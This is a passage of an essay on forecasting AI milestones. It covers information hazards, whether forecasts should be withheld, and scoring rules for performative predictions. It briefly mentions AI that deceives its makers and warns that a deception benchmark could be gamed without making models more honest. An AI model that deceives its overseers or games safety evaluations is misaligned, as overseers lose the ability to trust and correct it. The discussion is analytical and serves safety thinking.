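Forecasters could also **stop asking which company will be first**. If the leading labs are close together, asking only how soon any lab will reach a milestone should make them hurry less. But regulators would lose a useful hint about which company to inspect, and investors would lose information too. Because investors are willing to pay for that information, Polymarket and Kalshi would probably keep asking even if every nonprofit forecaster stopped.

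A more constructive option is to forecast safety milestones alongside capability ones. Suppose a site gave 2028 as the median date for AI that can do a lab's research by itself, and 2031 for a reliable method of detecting when such an AI is deceiving its makers. The three-year gap would be a clearer warning than either date alone. If published dates do speed labs up, the safety date might lead some of them to do more safety work.

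It is hard to write a fair resolution rule for such a milestone because a lab can't show that a model never deceives anyone as easily as it can show that the model solved a problem. People would probably settle for a benchmark of known deceptions, and labs could then train their models to do well on it without making them more honest. A high score would be worse than no score if it led a government to believe that the danger had passed.

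### When to withhold a forecast

The most drastic precaution is to delay a forecast or show it to only a few people. Ajeya Cotra took a milder one when she asked readers not to spread her main graphs on Twitter, though she gave other reasons for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) makes the general case for taking such precautions seriously. It defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

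Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for information that can do harm by drawing attention to a possibility that is already public, rather than by giving details such as a weapon's blueprint. Someone looking for a powerful technology has many options and benefits from knowing which one is promising. A forecast that an AI capability is two years away could be an attention hazard even if it contains no technical detail and every lab already knew the capability was possible.

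His discussion of military research gives another reason for withholding. If a country is far ahead in weapons but can keep only about one generation of them secret from its enemy, hurrying to invent the next generation doesn't extend its lead. The enemy soon catches up to where the country was, and both have more destructive weapons. A leading lab that hurried because of a forecast might likewise gain nothing over its competitors if its methods leaked quickly.

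However, the argument applies less well to forecasts than to blueprints. Bostrom deliberately excludes false information from it, and nobody can know in advance whether a forecast for 2030 is true. A forecaster who keeps a forecast private may be preventing critics from correcting a mistake.

Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, a rival that discovers a hidden forecast may conclude that the date is close. Forecasters who limit circulation would probably show the forecast to officials and lab executives, who are the people best able to start a race, while voters who might have objected would not know about it.

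The greatest drawback of withholding a forecast is the loss of public warning. In the earlier example, the government had 23 months to prepare for a dangerous capability after a forecast was published in January 2026, even though the forecast also made the lab hurry. If the forecaster had waited a year, the government would have had between 11 and 17 months, depending on how much the lab still hurried.

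Bostrom leaves the choice between openness and restraint open. He thinks ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that secrecy has often served special interests. He suggests that the best argument for almost complete openness may itself be about an information hazard, namely that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and each convenient exception weakens them. If forecasters hid an early date even once for the public's own good, people would have reason to doubt the next reassuring forecast.

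He also lists options short of secrecy. People can put less effort into discovering certain things, choose the format in which they present them, or provide more information when the danger comes from incomplete knowledge. A forecaster could choose not to work out which lab is ahead, and could put her doubts in the headline next to the date.

### Why paying for accuracy can backfire

Forecasting sites reward accuracy, usually with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting exactly what they believe. This is guaranteed only if their forecasts can't influence the event.

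Even an honest, perfectly informed forecaster scores better on predictable events. If the true chance is 50% and she reports 50%, her expected squared error is 0.25. If she correctly reports a chance of 10% or 90%, it is 0.09. This is why her best report was 0% in the earlier drift example, where the lab had a 30% chance.

Chan considers fining forecasters who misreport. Suppose a forecaster's honest estimate is 30%, and an auditor sometimes catches her misreporting, so her expected fine equals the square of the gap between her report and 30%. Her best report then rises from 0% to about 23%. A fine four times as large raises it to about 28%, but no fine of this kind raises it to 30% as long as the site also pays for accuracy.

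Flat pay combined with audits would solve the problem in Chan's model, since the forecaster would no longer earn anything by influencing the outcome. In practice, though, the auditor would have to know what the forecaster really believed, and a dishonest forecast about AI can look as plausible as an honest one. Flat pay also gives the forecaster less reason to study the question.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a better-designed scoring formula could, without audits, give the best score to a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that equals the probability that results from publishing it. The answer depends on the number of possible outcomes.

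When a question has two outcomes, such as yes and no, a scoring rule can make the gap between the forecaster's best report and the resulting chance as small as desired. This requires that any change in the forecast move the chance by no more than some fixed multiple of that change. A suitable rule exists however large that multiple is.

Such rules are impractical, though, because they work by making accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a human expert who could earn millions of dollars for forecasts near two thirds but only a few cents for forecasts near one half. In the kind of rule they use, halving the permitted error squares the ratio between the stakes, so a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10,000 to 1. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has a version of this problem.

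With three or more outcomes, for any given amount of influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. A forecaster can shift probability among the outcomes along a path where honest reports would all score the same. If her shift leads people to push the outcome toward something more predictable, her score goes up, and no scoring rule can block every such path at once.

This matters because many AI forecasts have more than two possible outcomes. "Which company will have the best model?" has at least five, and "In what year will AGI arrive?" has dozens. Splitting the year question into yes-or-no questions doesn't obviously help, because a forecaster who answers all of them still earns a combined score. In the researchers' simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses, the best-scoring reports were often noticeably inaccurate.

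Most people who forecast AI have too little influence for this to matter. A single Metaculus user barely moves the median, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market of many small traders ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. The temptation is greater for a famous forecaster or a lab's chief executive, who gains a reputation by being right.

Making forecasters compete might remove the temptation to lie. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, studies a decision-maker who asks for forecasts conditional on each possible action and then chooses one. Suppose a government wants to avoid an AI accident, and one policy has a 50% chance of success while the other has 25%. A single forecaster, scored on accuracy, can get a better score by claiming that the first policy has only a 20% chance. The government then picks the second policy, which is worse but easier to predict, and never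 tests the false forecast about the first.

Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and paying each one according to how much she beats the others' average. If one of them steers the government toward a more predictable policy, everyone's score improves equally, so she gains nothing. He proves that the government can then find its best policy if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. AI forecasters are far from knowing them. Several competing labs also react to their forecasts, and none has agreed to choose its plans by Hudson's rule.

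Even an accurate forecast may do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that each would be accurate if published. Under squared error, the newspaper would earn the same score for publishing 10% or 90%, although publishing 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and publishing 90% very probably ruins it.
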